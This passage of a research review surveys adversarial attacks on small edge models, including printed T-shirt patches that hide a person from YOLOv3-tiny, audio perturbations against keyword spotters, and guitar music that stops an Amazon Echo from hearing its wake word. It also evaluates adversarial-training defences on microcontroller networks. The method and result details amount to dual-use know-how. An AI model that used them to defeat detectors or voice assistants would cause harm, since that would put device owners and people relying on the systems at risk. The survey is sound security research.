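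Creases in cloth can also weaken a patch. When Guesmi and colleagues simulated creases and other distortions, YOLOv3-tiny's score with Hu and colleagues' patch rose from 10.0% to 69.2%, so the patch had lost most of its effect. With DAP, the patch Guesmi and colleagues designed, the score rose only from 6.5% to 15.4%. DAP is made without a GAN, by adjusting the pixels directly while keeping them close to a chosen picture, such as a photograph of a dog.

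This comparison favours DAP, which was trained on simulated creases. When Guesmi and colleagues trained a GAN-made patch with creases, rotation and noise, it scored 29.8% at τ = 1 and 21.5% at τ = 100. Most of the weakness therefore seems to come from the training rather than the GAN. The DAP paper also reports the same two scores, 6.54% and 15.44%, in a separate test as the effect of making the patch smaller, so it isn't clear whether creases, size or both caused the change.

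### A T-shirt in front of a camera

Guesmi and colleagues also printed both patches on T-shirts and filmed a person wearing them about 3 metres from the camera. He moved around, wrinkled the shirt on purpose, and sometimes covered the patch with his hand to show how the detector behaved without it.

The paper reports rates of 57.2% and 56.7% for the GAN-made patch, but its definitions allow two readings. Either the detector missed the man in 57.2% of frames with the patch visible and 56.7% with it covered, or the patch was visible in 57.2% of the frames where the detector missed him and 56.7% of those where it found him. On both readings, the GAN-made patch made almost no difference, while DAP had a large effect, with corresponding rates of 92.0% and 40.3%.

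This test is weak evidence against GAN-made patches in general, because it used only one video per shirt, all of the same person, and a rival team had made the GAN patch without training it on creases. It does show that a patch can almost completely defeat a detector in edited images yet have no effect on cloth.

The abstract of the same paper reports 65% success against YOLOv3-tiny "deployed in edge-based smart cameras". That rate isn't among those from the film, and the main text names no camera or processor. *Patch of Invisibility* describes its target detectors as designs "predominantly deployed on edge hardware", which identifies the type of model but not the machine that ran them. Guesmi and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper by Bai, Luo and Zhao on inconspicuous patches against image recognition on mobile devices, so patches may have been tried on phones even though no device is named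 here.

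## How are speech and sound models attacked?

Unlike an image, speech arrives over time. An attacker who wants to change a command while someone is saying it has about a second to act, and can't alter the part that the microphone has already picked up. A trained generator removes most of the computing delay, though it may still need the complete recording. In the clearest success against a consumer device, researchers used PGD, without a generator, to compose guitar music that stopped an Amazon Echo from responding to its wake word.

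A microphone produces a waveform, a list of numbers that follows the air pressure. At 16,000 readings a second, a common rate for speech, a one-second clip has about five times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. For many speech models, software first converts the waveform into a spectrogram by cutting it into short frames and measuring each frame's energy in each frequency band. Many small models use mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact summary of the logarithms of those energies.

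The logarithm makes quiet bands easy to disturb. If a perturbation adds 10 units of energy to every band, the logarithm rises by about 0.1 in a band that already has 100 units, but by 2.4 in a band with 1 unit. A listener is also more likely to notice an added sound in a quiet band, so the attacker has to balance the larger change against the risk of being heard.

The typical speech task on an edge device is keyword spotting, which means recognising a few fixed words. Jabbeen, Kumar and Sen explain in *SpotOn* that voice assistants detect wake words such as "Alexa" on the device and send longer requests to the cloud. A smartwatch may also handle commands such as "start" and "stop" locally. These models can be tiny. *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU* (2025) describes one with 27,649 parameters, which take up 108 kilobytes at full precision.

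### What a listener notices

Audio researchers usually give the size of a perturbation in decibels. Xie, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model*, compare the peak of the perturbation δ with the peak of the recording $x$:

$$D(x,\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max(\delta)}{\max(x)}.$$

If a recording peaks at 1, the largest value the format allows, a perturbation bound of 0.03 is about −30 dB relative to the peak. If it peaks at 0.4, a bound of 0.05 is about −18 dB. A given bound allows more noticeable noise on a quiet recording than on a loud one.

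A peak takes no account of how long a sound lasts. Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, instead average over all $N$ values of a perturbation $v$:

$$\mathrm{SPL}(v) = 20\log_{10}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}v_n^2}.$$

A burst that stays at 0.5 for a hundredth of a second, followed by silence for the rest of the second, has a peak of −6 dB but an average level of −26 dB.

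Neither measure accounts for masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds of similar pitch. Li, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Music*, put masking into the attacker's loss. For each of $K$ frequencies, they estimate a threshold $\eta_x(k)$ below which the original sound would hide the perturbation, and penalise only the excess:

$$L_\eta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \max\big(0,\; p_\delta(k) - \eta_x(k)\big).$$

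Here $p_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's level at frequency $k$. If two frequencies have thresholds of 40 and 30 dB and the perturbation's levels are 35 and 38 dB, the first adds nothing, the second adds 8, and the average is 4. This loss works like AdvGAN's hinge loss, but with a separate limit for each frequency. The perturbation can't be hidden during silence because there is no sound to mask it.

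### Thirty-seven seconds for one word

In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) used a genetic algorithm for an early attack on a keyword spotter. The attack starts with copies of a clip, each with random noise in some of its values. In each round, it mixes pairs of copies, favouring those for which the model gives the target word the highest probability, and occasionally adds more noise. It stops when the target word becomes the model's top prediction, or after 500 rounds.

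They avoided gradients because they considered the MFCC step an obstacle to backpropagation. But Carlini and Wagner's attack on the speech recogniser DeepSpeech, in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), used a form of the MFCC calculation that allows backpropagation (Yakura and Sakuma, *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, 2018).

Alzantot and colleagues took 500 one-second clips, each of one of ten words, and tried to make a speech model label each clip as each of the other nine words. They succeeded in 87% of the 4,500 cases. The noise affected only the lowest 8 bits of each 16-bit audio sample, so it stayed below 1% of the full range. When 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful clips, they gave the original word 89% of the time and the attacker's word 0.6% of the time. The remaining errors may not all come from the attack, because the study reports no comparison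 with unaltered clips.

This attack needs access to the model's scores, because its algorithm ranks candidates by the target word's probability. Jabbeen and colleagues, however, describe it as needing only the predicted label.

The attack took a median of 37 seconds per clip on a desktop computer with a Titan X graphics card. An attacker can wait that long when preparing a recording in advance, but not when trying to interfere with someone who is speaking. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that Carlini and Wagner's attack was even slower, at about an hour per example.

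### FAPG makes the perturbation in one pass

Xie and colleagues trained a generator called FAPG (fast audio adversarial perturbation generator). It uses Wave-U-Net, a network originally designed to separate mixed sounds. Five blocks shorten the waveform while extracting features from it, and five more expand those features into a perturbation as long as the input clip.

FAPG stores a learned array of numbers for each class and attaches the target class's array to the features in the middle of the generator, where they are most compressed. To turn "yes" into "no", the attacker selects the array for "no". Each training batch uses a randomly chosen target class and updates the generator and that class's array together.

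FAPG takes 2.4 megabytes of memory for ten spoken commands, compared with 23.8 for ten separate generators. For 109 speakers, it takes 3.5 megabytes, compared with 259 for separate generators.

The generator's raw output is $G_t(x)$. FAPG clips each value to between −τ and τ, adds the resulting perturbation δ to the recording, and minimises

$$-\ln p_f(t\mid x+\delta) + \beta\,\|\delta\|_2, \qquad \beta = 0.1.$$

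The bound τ starts at 0.1 and falls during training to 0.03 for speech and 0.05 for environmental sounds. The generator can therefore learn to fool the model with louder noise before it has to do so with quieter noise. Xie and colleagues found that this made training converge better.

FAPG uses a generator but no discriminator, so it is not a GAN attack. Only the L2 penalty and the bound limit the perturbation, and neither accounts for masking.

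Unlike AdvGAN's usual misclassification loss, FAPG's misclassification loss keeps falling after the target class becomes the most likely one. Raising that class's probability from 0.51 to 0.99 reduces this part of the loss from 0.67 to 0.01. FAPG's examples may therefore end up further past the border between classes, which should help them still work after 8-bit rounding. The FAPG paper reports no test on a quantised model.

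The tests covered recognising ten spoken commands, identifying 109 speakers and classifying ten kinds of environmental sound. All the attacks were targeted, used the same perturbation bounds and had white-box access for training or for computing gradients. Each cell gives the attack success rate and the time per example.

| Task | FGSM | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | FAPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 11.9%, 0.05 s | 96.0%, 1.36 s | 97.9%, 9.16 s | 97.8%, 0.05 s |
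| Speakers | 1.7%, 0.05 s | 97.5%, 4.33 s | 98.1%, 10.74 s | 98.4%, 0.05 s |
| Environmental sounds | 14.5%, 0.05 s | 91.7%, 1.85 s | 92.6%, 4.69 s | 92.9%, 0.05 s |

FAPG is about as successful as the slow attacks and as fast as FGSM, though FGSM barely beats random guessing here. The "214×" speedup in the abstract is over Carlini and Wagner's attack on speaker recognition. On spoken commands, the task closest to an edge device's, FAPG is 27 times faster than PGD. Xie and colleagues report that PGD's success drops to 12% or less when every attack is limited to 0.065 seconds, but that is only enough time for one PGD step.

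FAPG is fast, but it can't alter a word as it is being spoken because it needs the complete clip as input. It suits an attacker who has broken into the path between microphone and model and can delay the sound by a little over a second. Running the generator on the same chip as the keyword spotter could be difficult, because it takes up 2.4 megabytes, about 22 times the spotter's 108 kilobytes.

### One perturbation for every recording

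A universal perturbation removes the need to wait for the recording. To make one, Xie and colleagues keep FAPG's trained generator and class arrays fixed and replace the input recording with a list of adjustable numbers, $U$. They then adjust $U$ so that the generator's output works on as many training recordings as possible:

$$\min_U\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[-\ln p_f(t\mid x+G_t(U)) + \beta\,\|G_t(U)\|_2\big].$$

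The same $U$ works for every target class, because the class arrays still determine which perturbation the generator produces. Xie and colleagues call this version UAPG. A one-second perturbation takes 32 kilobytes at 16 bits per value.

With white-box access, UAPG's targeted success rates were 89.9% on commands, 89.6% on speakers and 86.1% on environmental sounds. The speaker rate is only 3.4 percentage points above that of an earlier targeted attack, and the environmental sound rate is only 0.7 points above that of an earlier one by Abdoli and colleagues, who don't use a generator. They adjust the perturbation directly to minimise the sum of its average level and Carlini and Wagner's misclassification loss, and report that this can succeed even when the attacker has only one recording from the target dataset.

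Xie and colleagues also trained UAPG on surrogates and tested it on different models. It caused errors on 73.5% of commands, 80.5% of speaker recordings and 69.3% of environmental sounds. These figures count any wrong class as an error, and the models already misclassified 7% to 17% of unaltered recordings. For commands, the surrogate came from a paper on keyword spotting for microcontrollers, but the experiment didn't involve a microcontroller.

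In these tests, the perturbation and the clip started at the same moment. Someone playing the perturbation in a room wouldn't know exactly when the next word would start, and the paper reports no test in which the two started at different times. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists AdvPulse, a 2020 attack that uses perturbations shorter than a second against speech and speaker recognition.

### What discriminators do in audio attacks

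Ba Nabila, Viegas and colleagues trained a GAN to attack models that detect broken drone propellers by their sound, in *A Generative Adversarial Network-based Attack for Audio-based Condition Monitoring Systems* (2023). The generator takes the spectrogram of one kind of sound, such as that of an intact propeller, and produces a sound for the attacker to play nearby.

Eight discriminators train against the generator. Five compare sounds at different repeating periods, and three at different sampling rates. Their "real" examples are the differences $x^T - x^B$, where $x^T$ is a recording of the class the attacker wants and $x^B$ is one of the class the generator starts from. The generator's loss combines a least-squares GAN loss with one term that compares the discriminators' internal features and another that compares spectrograms.

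None of these losses uses the propeller classifier, so the attacker doesn't need access to it, only recordings of intact and broken propellers. The discriminators replace AdvGAN's target model in guiding the generator, leading it towards sounds typical of the difference between the two classes. The attack works only if the classifier responds to that difference as expected.

The tests used recordings from a drone's own microphones and three classifiers: ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-169. Their F-measure, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false alarms and missed faults, was 0.96 or 0.97 on unaltered recordings. Ordinary noise, such as voices and engines, lowered it to 0.90. The generated sounds at the same level lowered it to 0.78, 0.72 and 0.56.

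Ba Nabila and colleagues also report a mean success rate of 40%, but don't explain how they calculated it. Their error rates for ResNet-18 are puzzling too. Under the attack meant to cause false alarms, the false-alarm rate was only 18%, compared with 16% under ordinary noise, while the rate of missed faults rose from 4% to 29%. The paper's text gives the false-alarm rate as 36% instead of 18%.

The attack may also be harder to carry out than the paper suggests. At the level used in this comparison, the propeller noise at the microphone is only ten times as powerful as the attacker's sound. A loudspeaker would have to be very loud or very close to a flying drone to reach that level. The researchers didn't face this problem because they added the sounds to existing recordings.

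A discriminator could also disguise an attack as a familiar sound. Yakura and colleagues, who made the moth-shaped image patches, used a similar GAN on audio to try to make a perturbation sound like birdsong. None of these studies compares the same audio generator with and without a discriminator, so they don't show whether adding one would improve FAPG.

### Acting before the word is finished

Gong and colleagues designed an attack for live speech. At each moment $t$, the attacker chooses the added sound $r_t$ using only what has already arrived:

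$$r_t = g(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_{t-d-1}).$$

Here $d$ is the delay for computing and playing the sound. Waiting gives the attacker more information about the word but leaves less of the word to disturb.

They simplified the problem by allowing only five bursts of noise, each a hundredth of a second long, at a fixed volume. The attacker just has to decide when to play them. Training has two stages:

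1. A slow search, which has the complete recording, finds five good moments for the bursts. It uses the target model's scores to judge each attempt.
2. A neural network learns to predict those five moments from the part of the recording that has arrived so far.

During an attack, the network updates its predictions every hundredth of a second. Suppose that, 0.30 seconds into a word, it predicts that the third burst should come at 0.45 seconds. If new sound at 0.40 seconds changes the prediction to 0.38 seconds, that moment has already passed, so the attack plays the burst immediately.

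The target was the same type of keyword spotter that Alzantot and colleagues attacked. The live attack changed the predicted word up to 43.5% of the time, and the slow search up to 90.5%. Both used the model's output scores and counted any wrong word as a success.

The bursts came an average of 0.114 seconds away from the moments chosen by the slow search. When the network had the whole recording, its predictions were still off by 0.109 seconds, about 11 times the length of a burst, so not knowing the rest of the word explains little of the error. The main difficulty was therefore learning to imitate the search. The search can find different moments each time it runs on the same clip, so there was no single right answer for the network to learn.

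The 43.5% success rate required bursts of noise at the maximum volume of the audio format. Gong and colleagues say the noise is audible even at low volume, but sounds like ordinary interference from a loudspeaker. They added it digitally and didn't simulate how it would travel through a room.

Preparing the attack also takes many queries. The slow search tries about 750 sets of moments per clip, and the researchers ran it on more than 20,000 clips, for about 15 million queries in total. At one second per query, a real device would take nearly six months to answer them, so an attacker would need a copy of the model that runs faster than real time.

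Xie and colleagues report that UAPG beat the live attack by 73.5% to 43.5%, but under different constraints. UAPG added quiet noise throughout the clip, while the live attack added loud noise for only 5% of it. UAPG's result is still impressive because it came from a surrogate and the attack needed no information about the word being spoken.

### Playing an attack through the air

A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone all change a sound before it reaches the model. Yakura and Sakuma simulated these changes while computing a perturbation $v$ for a clip of music, so that DeepSpeech would transcribe it as a phrase $t$:

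$$\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_{h,w}\big[L\big(h * (x + B(v)) + w,\; t\big) + \lambda\,\|v\|\big].$$

The filter $B$ keeps only frequencies from 1,000 to 4,000 Hz, which ordinary speakers and microphones can handle. The room response $h$ adds echoes. A wall that returns a click 10 milliseconds later at 30% of its strength does the same to every other sound, and the operation $*$ adds up all these delayed, weaker copies. The researchers used 615 room responses recorded in many places. The term $w$ is random background noise.

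They tried two pieces of music and three phrases, including "open the door". They played the resulting audio through a speaker half a metre from a microphone, and also broadcast it to a portable radio in the same room. For each of the six combinations of music and phrase, they found an example that DeepSpeech transcribed as the chosen phrase in all ten trials with the speaker and all ten with the radio.

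Some of the chosen examples may have succeeded by luck, so this result doesn't mean the method always works. For each combination, they played about 500 versions from different stages of the optimisation and picked the quietest that never failed in 20 trials. A version with a true success rate of 80% would pass all 20 about 1% of the time.

Filtering, background noise and room responses each failed on their own. Filtering and background noise together could produce a successful "hello world" attack, but the perturbation was more powerful than the music. Adding the room responses reduced the perturbation's power by a factor of more than 20 on one piece of music and more than 30 on the other.

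Between 32% and 56% of listeners still said they heard something abnormal in the perturbed audio, though none made out the hidden phrase. They described the sound as fuzzy music or a bad phone connection.

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) tries to improve the simulation by training a neural network to predict how a recording will sound after playback. It then uses the network to make attacks on speaker verification. A generator such as FAPG could train through either kind of simulation, though its paper doesn't report testing this. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) says that people can typically hear attacks played through the air, and looks for ways to make them less obvious.

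### Guitar music against an Amazon Echo

Li and colleagues attacked the model that detects the word "Alexa". This model runs on the device and is updated less often than the speech recognisers in the cloud. The researchers couldn't get its weights, so they built a surrogate from Amazon's published descriptions of the design.

They then used PGD to adjust the pitch and volume of notes from a simulated guitar so that the surrogate would miss the wake word. The loss accounted for echoes in simulated rooms and included the masking penalty. The attack doesn't use a GAN or any other trained generator. The perturbation is clearly audible, but it sounds like background music.

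The researchers played the music from a laptop in a home while two people said "Alexa" at about 70 dBA, a measure of loudness adjusted for human hearing. They varied the positions of the laptop and the speaker. Adding up their results for each volume gives:

| Volume of the music | Times the Echo responded | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70 dBA | 20 of 270 | 7% |
| 60 dBA | 27 of 270 | 10% |
| 50 dBA | 62 of 270 | 23% |
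| 40 dBA | 107 of 270 | 40% |

Without the music, the Echo detected 92% of the wake words. It still responded at least nine times out of ten in every position when ordinary guitar music or random notes played at 70 dBA, so the attack did much more than drown out the speaker. The attack worked best when the laptop was close to the Echo, and lost its effect when the researchers left out the room simulation.

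Music that started a second after the wake word had no effect, but an attacker can avoid this timing problem by playing the music continuously. With the music on a loop, the Echo responded only four times out of 90.

The paper's main result, a fall in F-measure from 92.5% to 11.0%, is less reliable than these counts. It is calculated partly from a precision of 0.11, which would mean about eight false alarms for every correct detection, yet Li and colleagues say false alarms were relatively uncommon. The experiment also used only one home, and only two speakers for the position tests. Even so, it is strong evidence that a perturbation made on a surrogate can disable an edge model when played over the air. It doesn't show that music could make the Echo carry out a command chosen by the attacker.

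### Phones, commercial assistants and microcontrollers

*Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) presents AudioShield, a privacy tool that alters speech to stop automatic systems from transcribing it. The researchers played the altered speech from a laptop to Google Assistant and Alexa on a Redmi phone and to Siri on an iPhone 13 Pro. Averaged over several distances, AudioShield protected the speech from Google Assistant 73.3% of the time and from Siri 93.3% of the time. At 10 centimetres, it protected the speech from Google Assistant in all ten trials.

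These phones recorded the sound, but the recognition may have taken place in the cloud, where assistants often send longer speech. The result is weaker evidence about edge models than the Echo test, which attacked a function that runs on the device.

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Hearing Without Noticing?* that attackers still need large perturbations to fool commercial speech recognisers, which often makes the audio noisy or garbled and the attack easier to notice. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that alters a recording's features and then turns them back into sound. Its only surrogate was Whisper-small, a public speech recogniser, but it transferred to other recognisers and raised their word error rate by 26.6 points more than the best earlier method.

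Adversarial examples may be harder to transfer to keyword spotters. Deng, Ye and colleagues say that existing audio attacks transfer poorly. They also say that models for speech recognition, speaker verification and keyword spotting all rely mainly on features from short stretches of sound. An attacker could use a surrogate that relies on the same short stretches as the target, or copy the target by querying it.

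None of the audio attacks described here ran against a model on a microcontroller. Huckelberry and colleagues attacked only image models, but their label-copying method could also produce a surrogate for a keyword spotter. Their 50,000 queries would take about 14 hours if each were a one-second clip played in real time. An attacker could then train FAPG against the surrogate, or make a universal perturbation and store it in 32 kilobytes.

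## Can a small model be trained to resist?

Adversarial training makes a small network harder to fool, and most of the protection survives 8-bit rounding. But in the toughest test on microcontroller networks, the attack made the defended models misclassify more than half of the images. AdvGAN and AI-GAN do badly against adversarially trained classifiers, but in nearly all of those tests the attacker had trained the generator on an undefended version of the classifier.

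### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce the average loss on unaltered inputs. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues proposed, reduces the loss on the worst input within the perturbation bound:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.82 for "cat", so the loss is 0.2. A perturbation within the bound lowers the probability to 0.08 and raises the loss to 2.5. Ordinary training would barely adjust the weights for this photograph, while adversarial training would adjust them to reduce the loss of 2.5.

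Finding the exact maximum is impractical for most deep networks, so the defender runs PGD on every batch and trains on whatever it finds. An older and cheaper version uses FGSM. As Bai and colleagues describe it, this version mixes the losses on clean and altered images:

$$\alpha\,L(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,L\big(\theta,\;x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\;y\big).$$

Ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial examples made on other networks to the training data. Xiao and colleagues used a version that included clean images, FGSM examples for the network being trained, and FGSM examples for two ordinary networks with different architectures.

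This kind of training suits an edge device because the extra work happens before the device ships. The finished network has the same number of weights as it would with ordinary training and does the same amount of arithmetic for each input. By contrast, a filter that cleans the input has to run on the device every time.

### What the training costs

Seven steps of PGD add seven forward and backward passes per batch, so training takes roughly eight times as long. That may still be practical for a network small enough for a microcontroller.

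The loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs is a bigger problem. An adversarially trained network has to give the same answer everywhere within the bound around each training image. This can require a more complicated border between classes, and a small network has fewer weights to represent it.

Costa and Pinto found that PGD adversarial training made their three microcontroller networks less accurate when no attacker was present. Full-precision accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.2% on CIFAR-10, from 91.3% to 78.7% on person detection, and from 97.0% to 95.9% on coffee diseases. They didn't train larger networks on the same tasks, so it's unclear how much of the loss comes from the networks' small size.

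### AdvGAN against adversarially trained models

Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN on undefended models and tested its images on adversarially trained models with the same architectures. The table gives the attack success rates they report, with the usual perturbation bounds of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Architecture | FGSM training | Ensemble training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
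| MNIST | Model A | 8.0% | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| MNIST | Model B | 7.2% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| MNIST | Model C | 18.7% | 13.5% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 16.0% | 14.3% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-34 | 14.3% | 13.9% | 20.8% |

The undefended models had failed at least 94.7% of the time, so every defence helped a lot. AdvGAN still beat FGSM and the optimisation attack in 14 of the 15 cases. The exception was the PGD-trained Model B, where FGSM reached 9.0%.

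PGD training, the strongest of the three defences, appears to be the weakest in the CIFAR-10 results. Errors that the network makes even on clean images may explain this. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network misclassified 12.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and Xiao and colleagues took their Wide ResNet from the same group's code. Against the PGD-trained version of that Wide ResNet, the optimisation attack succeeded 13.9% of the time and AdvGAN 20.8%. If these rates count every misclassification as a success, the optimisation attack added only about 1 percentage point to the clean error rate and AdvGAN about 8. Xiao and colleagues describe their attacks as targeted but don't say how they counted successes in this test.

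### How much of AI-GAN's 10% is an attack?

A targeted attack that does nothing can still appear to succeed if the test includes images that already belong to the target class, because the model will assign many of them to that class. With ten classes and equal weight given to each as the target, the average apparent success rate with no attack is exactly 10%, regardless of the model's accuracy, because the model gives each image one of the ten labels.

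Xiao and colleagues' MNIST results can't include this effect. An accurate model would put nearly 10% of unaltered digits in the target class, but AdvGAN's success rate was as low as 5.6% and FGSM's as low as 1.6%.

Bai and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 are much harder to interpret. These are their success rates on PGD-trained models:

| Attack | ResNet-32 | Wide ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.98% | 1.00% |
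| Carlini and Wagner | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 11.41% | 9.87% |
| AdvGAN | 9.30% | 8.99% |
| AI-GAN | 9.57% | 9.91% |

Against models given the other two kinds of adversarial training, AI-GAN scored between 9.9% and 12.5%. Most of these scores are about what an attack with no effect would get if the test included images of the target class.

The AI-GAN paper gives conflicting evidence about whether its test included images that already belonged to the target class. Its text says the target is never the correct class, while its training algorithm draws the target from all the classes. In a separate transfer test, Carlini and Wagner's attack scored between 10.01% and 10.32% on all four undefended models, which strongly suggests that the test included such images. But the same attack scored almost zero on the PGD-trained models, which would be impossible if that test had included them too. Perhaps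 the attacks used different test images. AI-GAN's real success rate on these defended models could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10%.

### An attacker who knows about the defence

Neither paper's main tests involved an attacker who knew about the defence. Xiao and colleagues call this a weaker threat model, and Bai and colleagues also made their examples on the undefended networks. The tests therefore measure how well adversarial examples transfer between two models with different weights.

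An attacker who owns the device could do better by extracting the defended model's weights and training AdvGAN on them, or by using dynamic distillation to copy the model's outputs. Either method would train the attack against the defence, even if the attacker didn't know the defence existed.

The closest test is on Mądry and colleagues' public MNIST model, which Xiao and colleagues also attacked with white-box access. AdvGAN, with its generator trained directly against the defended model, lowered accuracy to 88.9%, compared with 91.7% for the optimisation attack, 93.7% for PGD and 95.2% for FGSM. The paper doesn't give the number of PGD steps, so the comparison with PGD is hard to judge. The defence still worked well against all four attacks. A small colour-image network may not do as well, since digits on plain backgrounds are much easier to protect against large perturbations.

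### Training against a generator

Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN could speed up adversarial training. Instead of running PGD on every batch, the defender would train a generator $G$ alongside the classifier:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_G\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\,x+G(x),\,y)\big], \qquad \|G(x)\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

One round would go as follows:

1. Run a batch of images through the generator, add the perturbations, and compute the classifier's loss.
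2. Update the generator to raise that loss, leaving the classifier fixed.
3. Make new perturbations with the updated generator.
4. Update the classifier to lower its loss on the new images, and usually on the clean ones as well.

This replaces seven passes through the classifier with one or two, plus the work of running and updating the generator. It could save a lot of computation when the classifier is large. But the generator may be many times larger than a classifier built for a microcontroller, and PGD could then take less computation.

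The method also offers weaker protection in principle. For any classifier,

$$\max_G\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+G(x),y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

A generator is a single network with limited capacity that has to produce the perturbations for all images, while PGD searches for the best perturbation for each image separately. A classifier can therefore learn to withstand the generator it was trained against and still fail against PGD.

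A generator may produce nearly the same pattern for every photograph, as some of Baluja and Fischer's did. A classifier trained on its output can learn to ignore that pattern without becoming much more robust to others. Updating the generator forces it to find new patterns, but the two networks may just keep repeating earlier attacks and defences.

Defenders could add some PGD examples to the training data, and should test the finished classifier with PGD and other attacks. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues report training a deployable classifier this way. The closest example is AI-GAN's discriminator, whose classifying head trains on images from both the generator and PGD. Bai and colleagues don't report how well that head resists either attack. They leave the use of generators for defence to future work.

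### Four training defences on microcontroller networks

Costa and Pinto tested four training defences on their networks, using STM32 Nucleo microcontroller boards. They retrained each network at full precision and then quantised it, because TensorFlow Lite Micro's number format doesn't allow the exact gradients needed to retrain the 8-bit version.

Two of the defences were PGD and ensemble adversarial training. A third, Sinkhorn adversarial training, also uses PGD examples but tries to bring the network's internal representations of clean and altered images closer together. The last was defensive distillation, in which a second network learns from the first one's probabilities. Both use a high temperature $T$, which flattens the probabilities:

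$$p_i = \frac{\exp(h_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(h_j/T)}.$$

Raw scores of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T=1$, but 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 at $T=50$. Training a network on smoother targets is meant to make it react less to small changes in its input.

The table shows the accuracy of the 8-bit networks. Costa and Pinto made the adversarial examples on the full-precision version of each defended network and transferred them to the 8-bit copy.

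| Task | Test | No defence | Distillation | Ensemble training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean images | 87.5% | 82.6% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 9.8% | 65.7% | 8.2% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | 5.6% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 18.0% |
| Person detection | Clean images | 91.0% | 82.9% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Person detection | AutoAttack | 2.2% | 69.7% | 2.3% | 81.4% |
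| Person detection | Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | 3.3% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 42.6% |
| Coffee diseases | Clean images | 97.0% | 95.0% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| Coffee diseases | AutoAttack | 9.5% | 91.8% | 10.4% | 76.9% |
| Coffee diseases | Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | 3.3% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Distillation seemed to work very well against AutoAttack but gave almost no protection against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the stronger of the two. The likely reason is gradient masking. A network trained at a high temperature and run at the normal temperature can produce probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the gradients of the usual loss nearly vanish. Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids much of this problem by using the network's raw scores.

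Ensemble training did no better against either attack, although it is meant to protect against examples made on other networks. Training on one set of adversarial examples doesn't guarantee protection from others, and the same concern applies to training against a generator.

PGD training was the only one of these three to help against both attacks on every task. It also forced Carlini and Wagner's attack to make larger changes, with the average L2 size on CIFAR-10 rising from 0.26 to 0.66. DeepFool, which looks for the nearest class border, had to move inputs about five times as far on CIFAR-10 and 13 times as far on person detection. Sinkhorn training moved the borders slightly further than PGD training did, with a similar loss of clean accuracy.

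### Why 73% under AutoAttack is less than it seems

Costa and Pinto chose attack settings just strong enough to bring the undefended networks' accuracy below random guessing. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack's average L2 change was 0.17. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, that is about 0.003 each, or less than one brightness level. They appear to have used about the same bound on the defended networks, so the 73.2% doesn't show how well PGD training would work at the usual 8/255.

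Carlini and Wagner's attack is a better test because it can enlarge the perturbation until it works. It left the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with 2.0% accuracy at full precision and 18.0% at 8 bits. Its perturbations had an average L2 size of 0.66, well below the 1.74 possible when each value changes by at most 8/255, though some individual values may have changed by more than that.

The person detector is also more accurate under AutoAttack (81.4%) than on clean images (78.5%). Attacks don't normally correct a classifier's mistakes, so the two figures probably come from different samples of images.

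Direct attacks on the 8-bit networks add little evidence about whether training helps. The L∞ Square attack left the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with 79.0% accuracy. The undefended network kept 82.3% because rounding was already interfering with the attack. The Boundary attack left the PGD-trained network with 79.5% accuracy, but GeoDA left it with 13.0%. GeoDA needed much larger changes than on the undefended network, with an average L2 size of 5.12 instead of 2.08.

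Costa and Pinto conclude that, among the defences they tested, those that work at full precision also work after quantisation. Their results support this for PGD training. The reverse doesn't hold, because rounding alone can make a poor defence look good. With distillation as the defence, the full-precision CIFAR-10 network was 50.0% accurate under the L2 Square attack, while the 8-bit copy was 80.0% accurate.

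These tests are more demanding than those of AdvGAN and AI-GAN, since the white-box attacks used the defended network's own gradients. But the attacks weren't fully adaptive, because the attacker ignored the rounding while making the examples. The attacker could have simulated it, as Quantization Aware Attack does.

### Adversarial training after compression

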